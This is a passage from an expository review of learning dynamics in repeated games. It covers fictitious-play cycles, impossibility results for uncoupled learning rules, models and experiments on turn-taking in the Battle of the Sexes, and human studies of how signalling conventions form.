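In the only equilibrium of this game, both players choose at random and earn 1/3 each. On the cycle, one or the other earns 1 in every round, so together they earn 1 per round instead of 2/3. Players who never settle can therefore earn more than they would in equilibrium, as the biased sender did.

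Shapley thought that this kind of failure needs elements of both coordination and competition. It depends on where the players start, but not on the exact payoffs or how they break ties. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started players with random mixed strategies in a game of this type, and they reached equilibrium in about a third of the runs. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports that people cycle too. When fixed pairs played such games in experiments, average play was close to equilibrium, but the data contained strong cycles.

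### Coordination games that never coordinate

*On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) describes similar cycles in games where both players would be best off making the same choice. In one, two groups of academics choose among three doctrines, each of which has two versions. A group earns 24 if the other chooses the same version of the same doctrine and 6 if it chooses the other version. When they disagree about the version, each group adopts the one the other has just used, so they swap versions and disagree again. Meanwhile the next doctrine becomes more attractive, because it would have earned 18 against either version of the current one, while sticking with one version of the current doctrine would have earned 24 and 6 in turn, an average of 15. Eventually both groups move to the next doctrine in the same round, but in different versions.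 The first three spells of disagreement last 2, 14 and 74 rounds, and each later one is about five times as long as the one before.

This cycle is fragile, because a single agreement would end it and small changes to the payoffs would break it. The cycle in Foster and Young's second game is more robust. Two lovers each choose one of seven pairs of horses on a merry-go-round. They earn 6 each for riding side by side, but 5 and 4 for sitting on opposite sides, where they can see each other. From certain starting points, they chase each other round the circle for ever, three or four places apart, because they earn enough this way that neither ever finds it worth joining the other. Each pause between moves is more than twice as long as the pause two before it, and the twentieth lasts 99,719 rounds.

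Foster and Young blame endless cycling on two features of fictitious play. It has too little randomness to escape from bad paths, and it gives too much weight to the distant past. Forgetting alone isn't enough to fix this. In some coordination games with two options, a pair that fails to coordinate in the first round fails for ever, however many rounds the players remember. But if players remember a limited number of rounds and each consults a random sample of at most half of them, they reach a coordinated equilibrium from any start with probability one and stay there. Two people in a corridor, for example, would sometimes draw different samples, choose different sides and pass.

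### What no rule of a certain kind can do

Changing the learning rule may not prevent these failures in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no smooth, deterministic rule can reach equilibrium in every game if it uses only the current strategies and is uncoupled, meaning that players ignore each other's payoffs. This is true even of rules under which players don't try to earn more, and even if every game in question has only one equilibrium. The theorem assumes that a successful rule would make small deviations from equilibrium shrink exponentially.

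The core of the proof applies to the sender and receiver in the first table. The sender's equilibrium value of *p* is the one that leaves the receiver indifferent between its two ways of reading the signals, so it depends on the receiver's payoffs. If the receiver got a bonus of 0.1 for using the second reading, the equilibrium would move to *p* = 0.55, with *q* still at 1/2. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave *p* and *q* unchanged at that point. But the sender's payoffs are the same in both games and it cannot take the bonus into account, so it must also leave *p* unchanged at *p* = 0.55 and *q* = 1/2 in the original game, where that point is not an equilibrium.

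The bonus could have any small size, so an error in *p* alone never prompts the sender to correct *p*, and likewise an error in *q* alone never prompts the receiver to correct *q*. The real parts of the system's two eigenvalues give the rates at which small errors grow or shrink, so these errors die away only if both real parts are negative. The eigenvalues sum to zero because neither error leads to its own correction, so their real parts cannot both be negative.

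There are several ways round the theorem:

- **Knowing the type of game.** If interests are exactly opposed or exactly the same, a player's own payoffs reveal the partner's, and the game with the bonus cannot occur. Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules do converge in such games.
- **Memory.** The optimistic method, which reached a mixed equilibrium in the previous section, also uses the payoffs of the round before, so it isn't limited to the current strategies.
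- **Random search.** Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, prove that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach an equilibrium without randomisation, wherever one exists, with probability one. For example, a player could repeat its choice if both players did the same thing in the last two rounds and its own choice was a best reply, and otherwise choose at random. In the Lewis game, such a pair would stop moving but might stop at complete pooling.
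- **A weaker goal.** Some uncoupled rules reach correlated equilibria, in which the players' choices may depend on each other. Others stay near equilibrium most of the time but leave it again and again.

Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction on information, so a rule may use both players' payoffs in any way, but it must still be continuous and deterministic and have no memory. They consider a game in which each player has three options and the equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies. Under any such rule, some play outside the loop must stand still or keep moving without settling. Otherwise the rule would shrink the whole space, which has no hole, onto a ring, and no continuous process can do that.

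The theorem therefore rules out any learning rule under which the equilibria are exactly the points where players stay or to which they keep returning. The paper's abstract suggests something stronger, that some starting points never lead to equilibrium. But the theorem still allows a rule that takes every pair of players straight to one equilibrium chosen in advance, provided that pairs starting at the other equilibria also leave them.

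For non-degenerate games, whose equilibria are isolated points, Milionis and colleagues construct a learning rule whose only resting and recurring points are the equilibria. Every pair moves straight toward one equilibrium chosen in advance, unless it is already at another equilibrium, where it stays. Using the rule requires computing the chosen equilibrium first, which is believed to be infeasible for large games. The construction also doesn't cover most signalling games, which are degenerate because their pooling equilibria form continuous sets.

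Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't remove the obstacle either. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues find a whole region of games in which no rule's resting and recurring points are exactly the approximate equilibria, even if players may fall short of their best payoff by up to about 0.09. But most of these games are non-degenerate, so the rule that heads for a single equilibrium still works in them. Neither result covers random rules or rules with memory.

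Both impossibility theorems concern current strategies. Average strategies settle more easily, but they can also keep moving. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studies games with opposed interests in which a player has a whole region of equilibrium strategies, all of which use every option. The averages of fictitious play approach this region, but if they start outside it, they never converge to any one point in it, however the players break ties. This result does not cover the sender who wants the receiver to be wrong, because that sender's uninformative strategies form a thinner set.

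### Why urn learners with a common interest are spared

In the Lewis game, players who follow the basic urn rule cannot go round for ever. The expected value of the potential *H*, which measures their chance of success, never falls, and a pair that kept improving on average could not keep returning to where it began. In the loop at the start of this section, two of the four changes happened because the sender gained from them, although they lowered the receiver's chance of success from 68% to 32%. Players in the Lewis game share a payoff, so neither gains from such a change. They can still settle at partial pooling, where *H* has stopped rising.

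Even with a common interest, agents need the right learning rule to coordinate. The two people in the corridor share an interest but collide in every round because they both react to each collision in the same way. If they were urn learners, a collision would leave their urns unchanged, and each would draw again independently. Sooner or later they would choose different sides, which would make them more likely to choose those sides again.

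## Can two learners come to take turns?

The two people in the corridor wanted the same outcome, but some players who want to coordinate prefer different outcomes. Any fixed convention then leaves one of them permanently worse off. Taking turns solves this problem, but it is harder to learn than a fixed convention because each player has to change its choice right after a success.

### The Battle of the Sexes

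Economists study this problem with the Battle of the Sexes, the game of the two friends who prefer different restaurants. Each friend can insist, by going to their own favourite, or yield, by going to the other's. If one insists and the other yields, they eat together, which is worth 15 to the friend who insisted and 9 to the friend who yielded. Otherwise they eat alone and earn nothing:

| | Friend 2 insists | Friend 2 yields |
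|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 insists | 0, 0 | 15, 9 |
| Friend 1 yields | 9, 15 | 0, 0 |

The friends choose at the same moment and send no messages, so their past choices are the only signals they have.

A single round has three equilibria. In two of them, both strict, one friend insists and the other yields. In the third, each friend insists with probability 5/8. Insisting then earns 15 × 3/8 and yielding earns 9 × 5/8, both equal to 5.625, so neither friend can do better by changing. In this equilibrium, the friends meet in only 47% of rounds.

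If they play many rounds, their average payoffs depend on the pattern they fall into:

| Pattern | Friend 1 | Friend 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 always insists, friend 2 always yields | 15 | 9 |
| They alternate | 12 | 12 |
| Both randomise as in the third equilibrium | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| Both insist, then both yield, and so on | 0 | 0 |

Alternation gives the same total as a fixed convention, 24 per round, but shares it equally. In every round one friend insists and the other yields, so a friend who breaks the pattern earns nothing in that round, which makes alternation self-sustaining.

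### How strangers can start

In 1957, the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa guessed that players who could not talk would find this pattern by themselves: "after some preliminary jockeying, the players would settle on a pattern of alternation". Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, worked out how the jockeying could go. Their players follow a simple rule:

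1. Each player insists with probability *p*, independently of the other, until one insists and the other yields.
2. From then on, each player does what the partner did in the previous round.
3. If anyone breaks the pattern, both go back to randomising.

The probability *p* has to leave the partner indifferent between insisting and yielding. Suppose that each round matters 90% as much as the one before it. Lau and Mui's formulas then give an average value per round of 12.16 to the player who has the first good turn and 11.84 to the other. A player who is still randomising can expect 10.90, and a failed round delays this, so its value after a failure is 0.9 × 10.90 = 9.81. The odds of insisting must equal the ratio of the two gains from succeeding now:

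*p* / (1 − *p*) = (12.16 − 9.81) / (11.84 − 9.81) ≈ 1.16,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.536. The choices fit with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.497, so the average wait for the first success is 1/0.497, or about two rounds. Strangers who follow this rule therefore waste one round on average, and only about 3% of pairs are still randomising after five.

The wait is short because little depends on who goes first. If the players took longer turns, going first would matter more, and both would insist more often. With the same payoffs and the same 90%, the formulas give:

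| What the pair does after its first success | Chance that a player insists | Average wait in rounds | Value per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates every round | 0.54 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| Alternates every five rounds | 0.66 | 2.2 | 10.7 |
| Repeats the same outcome for ever | 0.87 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Lau and Mui prove in general that turns of a single round give the players the highest payoff. This may be part of why single-round turns seem natural to people.

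Lau and Mui assume that both players already have the rule in mind, so their result doesn't explain how learners could discover it. The result does show that randomness is essential. In *Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes*, a student project at MIT, Andalman and Kemp (2004) point out that two identical players who never randomise can never start to alternate, just as the two people in the corridor could never pass.

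### Why learning about single actions is not enough

Most of the learning rules described so far attach a weight or a forecast to each action. A player using such a rule can learn to insist, to yield, or to mix the two in fixed proportions, but it cannot learn to do the opposite of what it did last time. To take turns, a player needs either a memory of the last round or a two-round plan.

Two urn learners who add balls in proportion to their payoffs will not keep taking turns, even if someone first leads them through a thousand rounds of perfect alternation. In those rounds, each player earns 15 for insisting as often as 9 for yielding, so each urn ends up with about 15 balls for insisting to every 9 for yielding. When the players are left to themselves, each therefore insists with probability 5/8. This is the randomised equilibrium, and their average payoff drops from 12 to 5.625.

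Two players who use fictitious play do even worse. Each has seen the partner insist half the time and calculates that insisting will earn 7.5 and yielding 4.5. Both insist and fail for more than 300 rounds, until each has seen the partner insist more than 5/8 of the time. Then both yield and fail again, and they keep switching at the same time.

Without such training, these learners can still settle on a fixed convention, and a pair using fictitious play then never leaves it. Reinforcement also favours fixed conventions, because a success makes a player more likely to repeat the same action, whereas alternation requires a switch after every success. Experience-weighted attraction, a model developed by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho, combines fictitious play and reinforcement. It gives an action partial credit for what that action would have earned in rounds when the player chose another, but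 it still credits single actions.

Arifovic, McKelvey and Pevnitskaya (2006), in *An initial implementation of the Turing tournament*, compared such rules with pairs of people over 50 rounds. The game gave payoffs of 18 and 6 for meeting and 3 each for failing to meet. Simulated pairs using fictitious play came very close to one fixed convention. Pairs using reinforcement or experience-weighted attraction had widely scattered average payoffs, and none came close to the equal split that many human pairs achieved by alternating. The scatter could come from pairs that never settled or from pairs that settled late. The simulations also used parameter values from earlier studies of other games, so better-tuned versions might settle faster. But tuning would not help them alternate, because the rules cannot represent that pattern.

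### Learning whole strategies

Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues (2002), in *Learning Strategies*, kept reinforcement but had players learn which of 26 strategies to use for the repeated game. Each strategy has at most two internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the partner's action determines the next state. The strategies include always insisting, always yielding and switching every round.

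A player keeps a strategy for 20 rounds on average and then judges it by its average payoff over that time. Simulated players first train for a long time with changing partners, which represents the experience that people bring to the laboratory. They then play the 50 rounds that stand for the experiment.

After training in the Battle of the Sexes, players in a population of 1,000 strongly favoured four strategies. Two of these alternate mechanically, one starting with insisting and the other with yielding. The other two also alternate, but they adapt to the partner:

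- One insists, then yields, and goes on yielding until the partner has insisted.
- The other yields, then insists, and goes on insisting until the partner has yielded.

When either adaptive strategy meets any of the other three, the pair starts to alternate perfectly, usually within about three rounds. Two players using the same mechanical strategy fail in every round until one of them tries something else. Many simulated pairs came close to the equal split. When Hanaki and colleagues ran fictitious play and reinforcement of single actions on the same game, neither produced such a pattern.

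The drawback is the amount of training, which continued until the players' strategy choices had been stable for 20 blocks of 1,000 rounds or until it reached a limit of 500,000 rounds. Hanaki and colleagues also tried 324 combinations of parameter values and reported the one that did best on average across four games.

Ioannou and Romero (2014) built a similar model with the same 26 strategies and three different learning rules. According to Arifovic and Ledyard, whose own study follows, training usually took thousands of 100-round games, or hundreds of thousands of rounds. They object that such training is unrealistic and makes the players too alike, so that Hanaki and colleagues' simulated pairs alternate more often than people do.

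Other attempts avoided the long training but had limited success. In a model by Myung and Romero, players look for patterns of different lengths, but only 0.5% of 300 simulations led to alternation. Andalman and Kemp's learner assumes that its partner has two hidden states and estimates them from the partner's last seven moves. It often alternated with a copy of itself because its estimation procedure starts from random guesses, so the two copies could interpret the same history differently. A version that weighed all possible explanations together was fully predictable, and two copies of it never coordinated.

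### An experiment with 20 pairs

In *Learning to Alternate*, Arifovic and Ledyard (2018) tested a model of learning against their own experiments with people. In the first experiment, 20 fixed pairs at the California Institute of Technology played 40 rounds of the game with payoffs of 15 and 9. Arifovic and Ledyard tried to recruit people with little experience of games in which taking turns matters. Both players knew all the payoffs and saw each other's choices after each round.

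Players could also choose values between insisting (0) and yielding (1), in steps of 0.01. Choosing 0.5 gave both players, for certain, the average payoff of a coin toss between insisting and yielding. For example, a player who chose 0.5 against a partner who insisted earned 4.5, and the partner earned 7.5.

Arifovic and Ledyard classified each pair by its last four rounds. They required the two players' choices to be almost completely opposed in all four. They then added the squared changes in both players' choices from round 37 to 38 and from round 39 to 40. This sum is 4 for a pair that alternates perfectly and 0 for a pair with a fixed convention. They counted a sum above 3 as alternation, a sum below 1 as a fixed convention, and every other pair as "other".

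If both players chose by tossing coins, their choices would be opposed in all four rounds one time in 16, and they would then make both switches one time in four, so only one pair in 64 would count as alternating. However, the rule can wrongly count pairs who take longer turns, such as five rounds each, as having a fixed convention. Something like this happened in 16% of the pairs in the whole study, so the figures overstate how many pairs left one player with the worse outcome permanently.

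Of the 20 pairs, 40% alternated, 30% settled on a fixed convention and 30% did neither. The pairs that alternated started doing so in round 8 on average. This was still early in the game, but it took much longer than the two rounds that Lau and Mui's rule would need.

Arifovic and Ledyard then varied two conditions. In some treatments, players knew only their own payoffs. In some, the payoffs were unequal: one player's favourite paid that player 20 and the partner 10, the other's favourite paid 17 and 9, and failing to meet paid 3 each. There were about 20 pairs in each treatment:

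| Treatment | Fixed convention | Alternation | Other | Average round in which alternation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs known, equal | 30% | 40% | 30% | 8 |
| Payoffs known, unequal | 55% | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Payoffs hidden, equal | 52% | 29% | 19% | 8 |
| Payoffs hidden, unequal | 65% | 5% | 30% | 18 |

Hiding the payoffs reduced alternation, by far the most when the payoffs were unequal. This surprised Arifovic and Ledyard, because players who see only their own payoffs cannot tell whether their partner's are the same. They suggest that people start by assuming equal payoffs, and that those who try alternating give it up sooner when the assumption is wrong. But the rates of 29% and 5% mean that six pairs alternated in one treatment and only one in the other. If the two treatments were equivalent, a gap at least this large would arise about 9% of the time.

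### A learner with a stock of plans

Arifovic and Ledyard's model, Individual Evolutionary Learning, needs no training phase. Each simulated player carries a stock of plans, which are short sequences of choices and start out random. In every round, the player updates the stock in three steps:

1. It moves each plan forward by one round, so that the first choice in the plan becomes the last.
2. It changes a few plans at random, by altering a choice or making the plan longer or shorter.
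3. It refills the stock by repeatedly drawing two plans and keeping a copy of the one that would have earned more against the partner's actual choices.

When the player needs a new plan, it picks one from the stock with probability proportional to what the plan would have earned. The player uses only its own payoffs and the partner's past choices, so it has the same information as a person who cannot see the partner's payoffs. Good plans quickly become more common in the stock, so most pairs settle within 40 rounds.

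The model has one setting that matters here, the greatest length that a plan may have. Arifovic and Ledyard simulated 2,500 pairs for each length, using the equal payoffs:

| Longest plan | Fixed convention | Alternation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 rounds | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 3 rounds | 52% | 1% | 47% |
| 4 rounds | 37% | 1% | 62% |

When plans cover one round, the players cannot alternate, and nearly all pairs settle on a fixed convention. When plans cover two rounds, some pairs alternate. Pairs with longer plans do worse, because they have more patterns to try and rarely find matching ones within 40 rounds. The 1% rates are no higher than coin tossing would produce under the same test.

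Even with plans of two rounds, alternation is rare. The reason lies in what each plan earns per round against different partners:

| Player's plan | Partner always insists | Partner always yields | Partner alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always insist | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Always yield | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Alternate | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12 if the turns fit, 0 if they are in step |

Alternating is the best plan only against a partner who already alternates. Against any other partner, a fixed choice earns more, so the player discards its alternating plans before the partner starts to alternate.

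In the treatment with hidden and unequal payoffs, simulated pairs with plans of up to two rounds behaved almost exactly like human pairs. Of the simulated pairs, 64% settled on a fixed convention, 6% alternated and 30% did neither, compared with 65%, 5% and 30% of human pairs. Arifovic and Ledyard call this match particularly lucky and would not expect the same proportions from another 20 pairs. They tried four plan lengths, and only this one came close to the human results.

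### Players who begin with the idea

The same model predicted that 5% of pairs who knew both players' payoffs would alternate, but 40% did. In the experiment's records, a typical alternating pair had one player who took turns from the start and another who noticed and joined in. This suggests that the model failed because the first player arrived with the idea of alternating instead of learning it during the game.

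Arifovic and Ledyard therefore added "inspired" players, whose stock at the start contains only copies of the plan "insist, then yield". Nothing else changes, and an inspired player abandons the plan if it keeps doing badly. With equal payoffs, the simulated pairs behaved as follows:

| Pair | Fixed convention | Alternation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player inspired | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| One player inspired | 0% | 91% | 9% |
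| Both players inspired | 15% | 61% | 24% |

A single inspired player almost always teaches the other to take turns. While that player keeps alternating, the partner can earn 12 by following the pattern and at most 7.5 with a fixed choice. Two inspired players do less well because both begin by insisting. They stay in step and keep failing to coordinate until random changes to their plans shift one of them by a round.

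The share of inspired players in the population is the model's one new parameter. If 30% of players are inspired, for example, 42% of random pairs contain exactly one inspired player, 9% contain two and 49% contain none. Arifovic and Ledyard chose the share that fitted each treatment best:

| Treatment | Inspired players | Model: fixed, alternating, other | People: fixed, alternating, other |
|---|---|---|---|
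| Payoffs hidden, equal | 15% | 51%, 28%, 21% | 52%, 29%, 19% |
| Payoffs hidden, unequal | 0% | 64%, 6%, 30% | 65%, 5%, 30% |
| Payoffs known, equal | 25% | 40%, 41%, 19% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| Payoffs known, unequal | 18% | 44%, 32%, 24% | 55%, 40%, 5% |

The model fits the real sessions very closely when payoffs are hidden and loosely when they are known. Arifovic and Ledyard simulated 400 sessions of 20 pairs to see how much results vary by chance. In the worst case, with known and unequal payoffs, they estimate that about 89% of simulated sessions would fall closer to the model's average than the real one did. That isn't enough to reject the model, but with samples of 20 pairs, many other models could not be rejected either. Arifovic and Ledyard suspect the model leaves out that people may dislike earning less than their partner and may hold out in the hope that the partner gives in first.

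The model also doesn't explain where the idea of alternating comes from. The paper suggests that it may come from earlier experience of taking turns or from reasoning about the game, but acknowledges that without a theory of where such ideas come from, the model can fit results but not predict them. On this account, people who alternate mostly do so because one of them introduced the idea and the other learned to go along with it, not because they discovered it by trial and error.

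### Measuring turn-taking against chance

In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether learners would discover turn-taking on their own. The learners took turns less often than players who choose at random. They used Q-learning, as did the sender in the study by Calvano and colleagues.

In the Honey-Jar Game, two or more players race for one prize that is two steps away. At each step, every player moves or stays. A player who arrives alone earns 100 and the others earn nothing. If all players arrive together, nobody earns anything. With two players, the best pattern that treats them equally is taking turns winning. The game is harsher than the Battle of the Sexes because the player who yields gets nothing instead of 9.

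To measure turn-taking, Papadopoulos and colleagues slide a window along the record of the game, as many episodes long as there are players. Their main score, called CALT, multiplies two quantities for each window. One is the square of the number of different players who reached the prize divided by the total number of arrivals. The other falls from 1 to 0 as more players arrive together. For two players, their formula gives these values:

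| Two episodes in a row | Score |
|---|---|
| One player wins alone, then the other | 1 |
| The same player wins alone twice | 1/4 |
| One player wins alone once, and both arrive together once | 2/9 |
| Both arrive together twice | 0 |

Perfect alternation scores an average of 1 over all windows. If the players take turns winning two episodes at a time, they share the prize equally but score only 0.625.

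After 1,000 episodes of training, two learners who could remember the last winner scored 0.322, a third below the 0.486 scored by players who moved or stayed at random. The learners' score was closer to the 0.25 that a pair would get if one player always won than to the random score. Papadopoulos and colleagues convert 0.322 into 56.8% of perfect alternation by taking the square root, but random play reaches about 70% on the same scale.

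The score for random play can be derived from probabilities. When each player tosses a coin at every step, the chance that both arrive together is 5/27, so one player wins alone in 22 of 27 episodes, or about 81%. Two lone wins in a row go to different players half the time. Combining these chances with the scores in the table gives an expected score of about 0.48.

An alternation score needs a random baseline because players who choose at random also spread the wins between them, and some of that spread looks like taking turns. The baseline falls from 0.486 for two players to 0.111 for ten, so the same raw score can be above chance in one game and below it in another.

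Fairness measures especially need a random baseline. The two random players captured 82% of the available reward, and the one with fewer wins had 97% as many as the other. Both figures would usually be taken as signs of good coordination. Among the learners, the gap between fairness and turn-taking was widest in larger groups. With five players, the lowest total payoff was 96% of the highest, but the alternation score was 0.062, compared with 0.243 for random play.

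A fairness ratio does not depend on the order of events, so it is perfect even if one player wins the first 500 episodes and the other wins the next 500. Papadopoulos and colleagues also note that such ratios usually leave out players who earned nothing. If one of two players wins every episode, that player is therefore compared only with itself, and the ratio is again perfect.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons why the learners fail to take turns. Yielding is rewarded only in a later episode, and a learner has trouble connecting the two. Each learner also faces a partner whose behaviour is changing, and all the learners stop exploring at about the same time, which can lock in a poor pattern. In line with this, the alternation score rose while the learners were still exploring and fell below chance as exploration faded.

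Some of the learners could not represent turn-taking, although Papadopoulos and colleagues write that both of their designs could. One design sees only the players' current positions. Every episode starts from the same positions, so a fixed policy of that kind always leads to the same result. The learners that remembered the last winner did not have this limitation, but in pairs they scored no better.

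The study used a single set of learning parameters and gave pairs only 1,000 episodes, so Papadopoulos and colleagues present it as one documented failure and leave open whether better methods could beat chance. They did try a neural-network version of Q-learning with three players. It scored 0.126, slightly below the simpler learners (0.134) and far below random play (0.359).

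## What do pairs of people do?

People settle on a pattern far faster than urn learners do, often within 60 rounds. Researchers test this with abstract symbols on computer screens, so that players can't use words they already share. In most of the signalling experiments, though, players change partners every round, so the results apply directly to small groups and only indirectly to fixed pairs.

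### Learning a code from scratch

In *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues ran 20 sessions with 12 students each. Six students were senders and six were receivers throughout, and the computer paired them at random in every round. The sender saw one of two symbols, such as @ or !, and sent one of two others, such as # or %. The receiver saw only the symbol sent and guessed the original. Both then learned whether the guess was right. The computer shuffled the buttons so that nobody could coordinate by position. Each game lasted 60 rounds, and the students earned $4 for a right guess and $1 for a wrong one in two rounds drawn at random.

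| Game | Groups | Groups that reached a shared code or came close |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, equally likely | 4 | 4 |
| Two states, odds of 70:30 | 8 | 7 |
| Two states, odds of 90:10 | 8 | 4 |
| Three states, equally likely | 10 | 3 |

With two equally likely states, most players were using the code by round 30. In Bruner and colleagues' simulations, urn learners in groups of the same size needed an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95% of the best possible success rate, and 43,993 with three states. Andreas Blume and colleagues had already found in 1998 that groups of people learn codes quickly, but their players could look up everyone's past choices and had practised with the letters a and b. Bruner and colleagues removed both aids, and their groups still learned.

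Unequal odds made coordination harder, as the theory predicts. In the one group that failed at 70:30, the receivers ignored the signals and always chose the more common state. The results at 90:10 are harder to interpret because Bruner and colleagues judged each group by its last ten rounds. With six senders, that gives 60 plays, only about six of them in the rare state. In one group, the receivers responded to the two signals as if they had different meanings, but the senders used the distinguishing signal in the rare state only 25% of the time in the last ten rounds, compared with 66% over the last 25. Whether that group counts as coordinated therefore depends on how many rounds are included.

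None of the three-state groups ended in partial pooling, but ten groups are too few to show that people avoid it. If groups got stuck as often as Barrett's simulated three-state pairs, about 10% of the time, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no stuck groups among ten. All ten did better in their last ten rounds than in their first ten, and they still seemed to be improving when the game stopped. The seven groups without a code may therefore have been learning slowly rather than stuck, but 60 rounds are too few to tell.

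### Which rule do people follow?

Cochran and Barrett (2020), in *How signaling conventions are established*, used nearly the same design in 16 sessions, with 12 players in each, and varied the number of signals:

| States and signals | Groups | Groups that came close to the best possible code |
|---|---|---|
| 2 states, 2 signals | 8 | 7 |
| 2 states, 3 signals | 8 | 6 |
| 2 states, 6 signals | 8 | 5 |
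| 3 states, 2 signals | 12 | 3 |

Having more signals than states slowed people down, although simulated urn learners in the same set-up learned fastest with four signals for two states. People have to remember what each signal means, and a receiver who rarely sees a signal may forget. With six signals, receivers sometimes read a signal correctly and then misread it several rounds later.

People also committed to a choice faster than the urn rule predicts. After a first success, an urn learner with two options repeats the successful choice two-thirds of the time. In the two-signal game, about 90% of people repeated it. With three signals, an urn-learning sender would repeat it half the time, but 98% of human senders did. Yet people usually dropped a choice after a few failures in a row, no matter how often it had worked before.

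Cochran and Barrett concluded that most players used win-stay/lose-shift with inertia, changing a choice only after several consecutive failures. In the game with two states and two signals, simulated players with an inertia of 2 matched the human success rates more than eight times as closely as urn learners did. The comparison covers only the groups that reached a code, and the plain urn rule is easy to outperform. Cochran and Barrett accept that urn learners with larger rewards or with punishment might fit better. Blume and colleagues found in 2002 that reinforcement learning approximates human play well, but they too noticed that recent results counted for more than old ones. The evidence for this recency effect is stronger than the evidence for any exact rule.

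A person's inertia is hard to measure because a player who would tolerate five failures reveals this only by failing five times in a row. The switches that researchers see therefore come disproportionately from impatient players. Cochran and Barrett also counted the failures that players tolerated before a success, which gives a lower limit on inertia. Together, the two counts suggest that most players had an inertia above 1. Senders were slightly more patient than receivers, whereas the simulations in *The efficacy of human learning in Lewis-Skyrms signaling games* worked best when receivers were more patient than senders. Three senders never changed their original choices, and one sender said afterwards that they had planned to pick a code and let the receivers learn it.

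A sender who gave up on a signal tended to choose one that was not already in use for another state, rather than switching at random as the basic rule assumes. Some players fitted no rule that Cochran and Barrett could identify, and at least one seemed to probe and adjust.

With three states and only two signals, every code sometimes fails, so a player who changes after failures cannot settle on one. Only three of the 12 groups came near the best possible success rate of two-thirds, and playing 90 rounds instead of 60 did not help. Simulated groups of urn learners nearly always reach that rate, but they had a million rounds. The three successful groups had all played this game last, after learning good codes in two easier games. They may have worked out that some failures were unavoidable.

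It is unclear whether fixed pairs follow the same rule. In a group, a failure may only mean that a player has met an odd partner, so the player has a good reason to wait before changing strategy. A player who always has the same partner lacks that reason, and Cochran and Barrett suspect that inertia might then shrink or disappear.

### Choosing blind and choosing in sight

Players without a code can still coordinate if they see each other's past actions. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares three versions of several two-player games: one with free messages, one in which players could observe past actions, and one with neither. Messages and observation each made coordination more likely and raised payoffs.

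Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, let players watch each other during the round. They recruited 284 fixed pairs online, and their main comparisons cover 223. In their game, the Battle of the Exes, two former partners want to avoid each other, but both prefer the better of the town's two coffee shops. Each player moves a marker to one of two targets. If the players choose different targets, one earns 1 cent and the other 2 cents (low stakes) or 4 cents (high stakes). If they choose the same target, neither earns anything.

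Some pairs chose at the same moment and could not change course, while others could see each other move and turn round at any time. The computer put the better target at the top or the bottom at random in each round, so pairs had two fair conventions. They could take turns going to the better target, or one could always go to the top and the other to the bottom, which left the better payoff in each round to chance. Pairs played 60 rounds at low stakes and 50 at high stakes.

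| Version | Efficiency | Fairness | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at once, low stakes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Choosing at once, high stakes | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Moving in sight, low stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Moving in sight, high stakes | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Efficiency is the share of the available money that the pair earned. It equals the share of rounds without a collision, because every such round pays the same total. Fairness is the number of times one player got the better payoff divided by the number of times the other did, with the smaller number on top. Unpredictability measures how hard it is to guess the next outcome from the previous ones, so a low figure means a stable pattern.

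The fairness scores, like the turn-taking scores, need to be compared with chance. Two players who tossed coins for 50 rounds would average over 0.7, which is higher than the average for any group of human pairs. The human averages combine pairs who shared the better payoff almost equally with pairs in which one player nearly always took it.

Watching helped because a player could give way in time. When both headed for the better target, one often turned towards the other target before they collided. Hawkins and Goldstone recorded how far into the round this happened. In the early rounds, players held out longer at high stakes than at low stakes, but by a third of the way through the experiment they were giving way sooner, and they continued to. Hawkins and Goldstone conjecture that costly disputes pushed high-stakes pairs to agree on a convention, while low-stakes pairs could afford to sort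 out each round as it came.

The low-stakes pairs who could watch had the least stable pattern of all and never settled, yet they earned as large a share of the money as the high-stakes pairs because they solved the problem afresh each time. Their conflicts also increased in the last few rounds, which would distort any test, such as Arifovic and Ledyard's, that judges convergence by how a pair finishes.

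### A model with reflexes

*Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) simulates players of the same game. Each player has a lower part, made of reflexes that steer it towards the targets and away from the other player, and an upper part, which is a reinforcement learner. Based on whether the player got the better target, the worse one or nothing in the last round, the upper part either aims for one target, by switching off the reflex that attracts the player to the other, or leaves the reflexes alone. When players can't change course, only the upper part is active.

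When players could see each other move, 50 simulated pairs at each level of stakes reached an efficiency of 0.86 to 0.88, close to the human figure. Both parts were necessary, since pairs with only one of them scored between 0.45 and 0.51. When the simulated players had to choose at once, their efficiency was about 0.45, compared with about 0.7 for people and 0.5 for choosing by coin toss.

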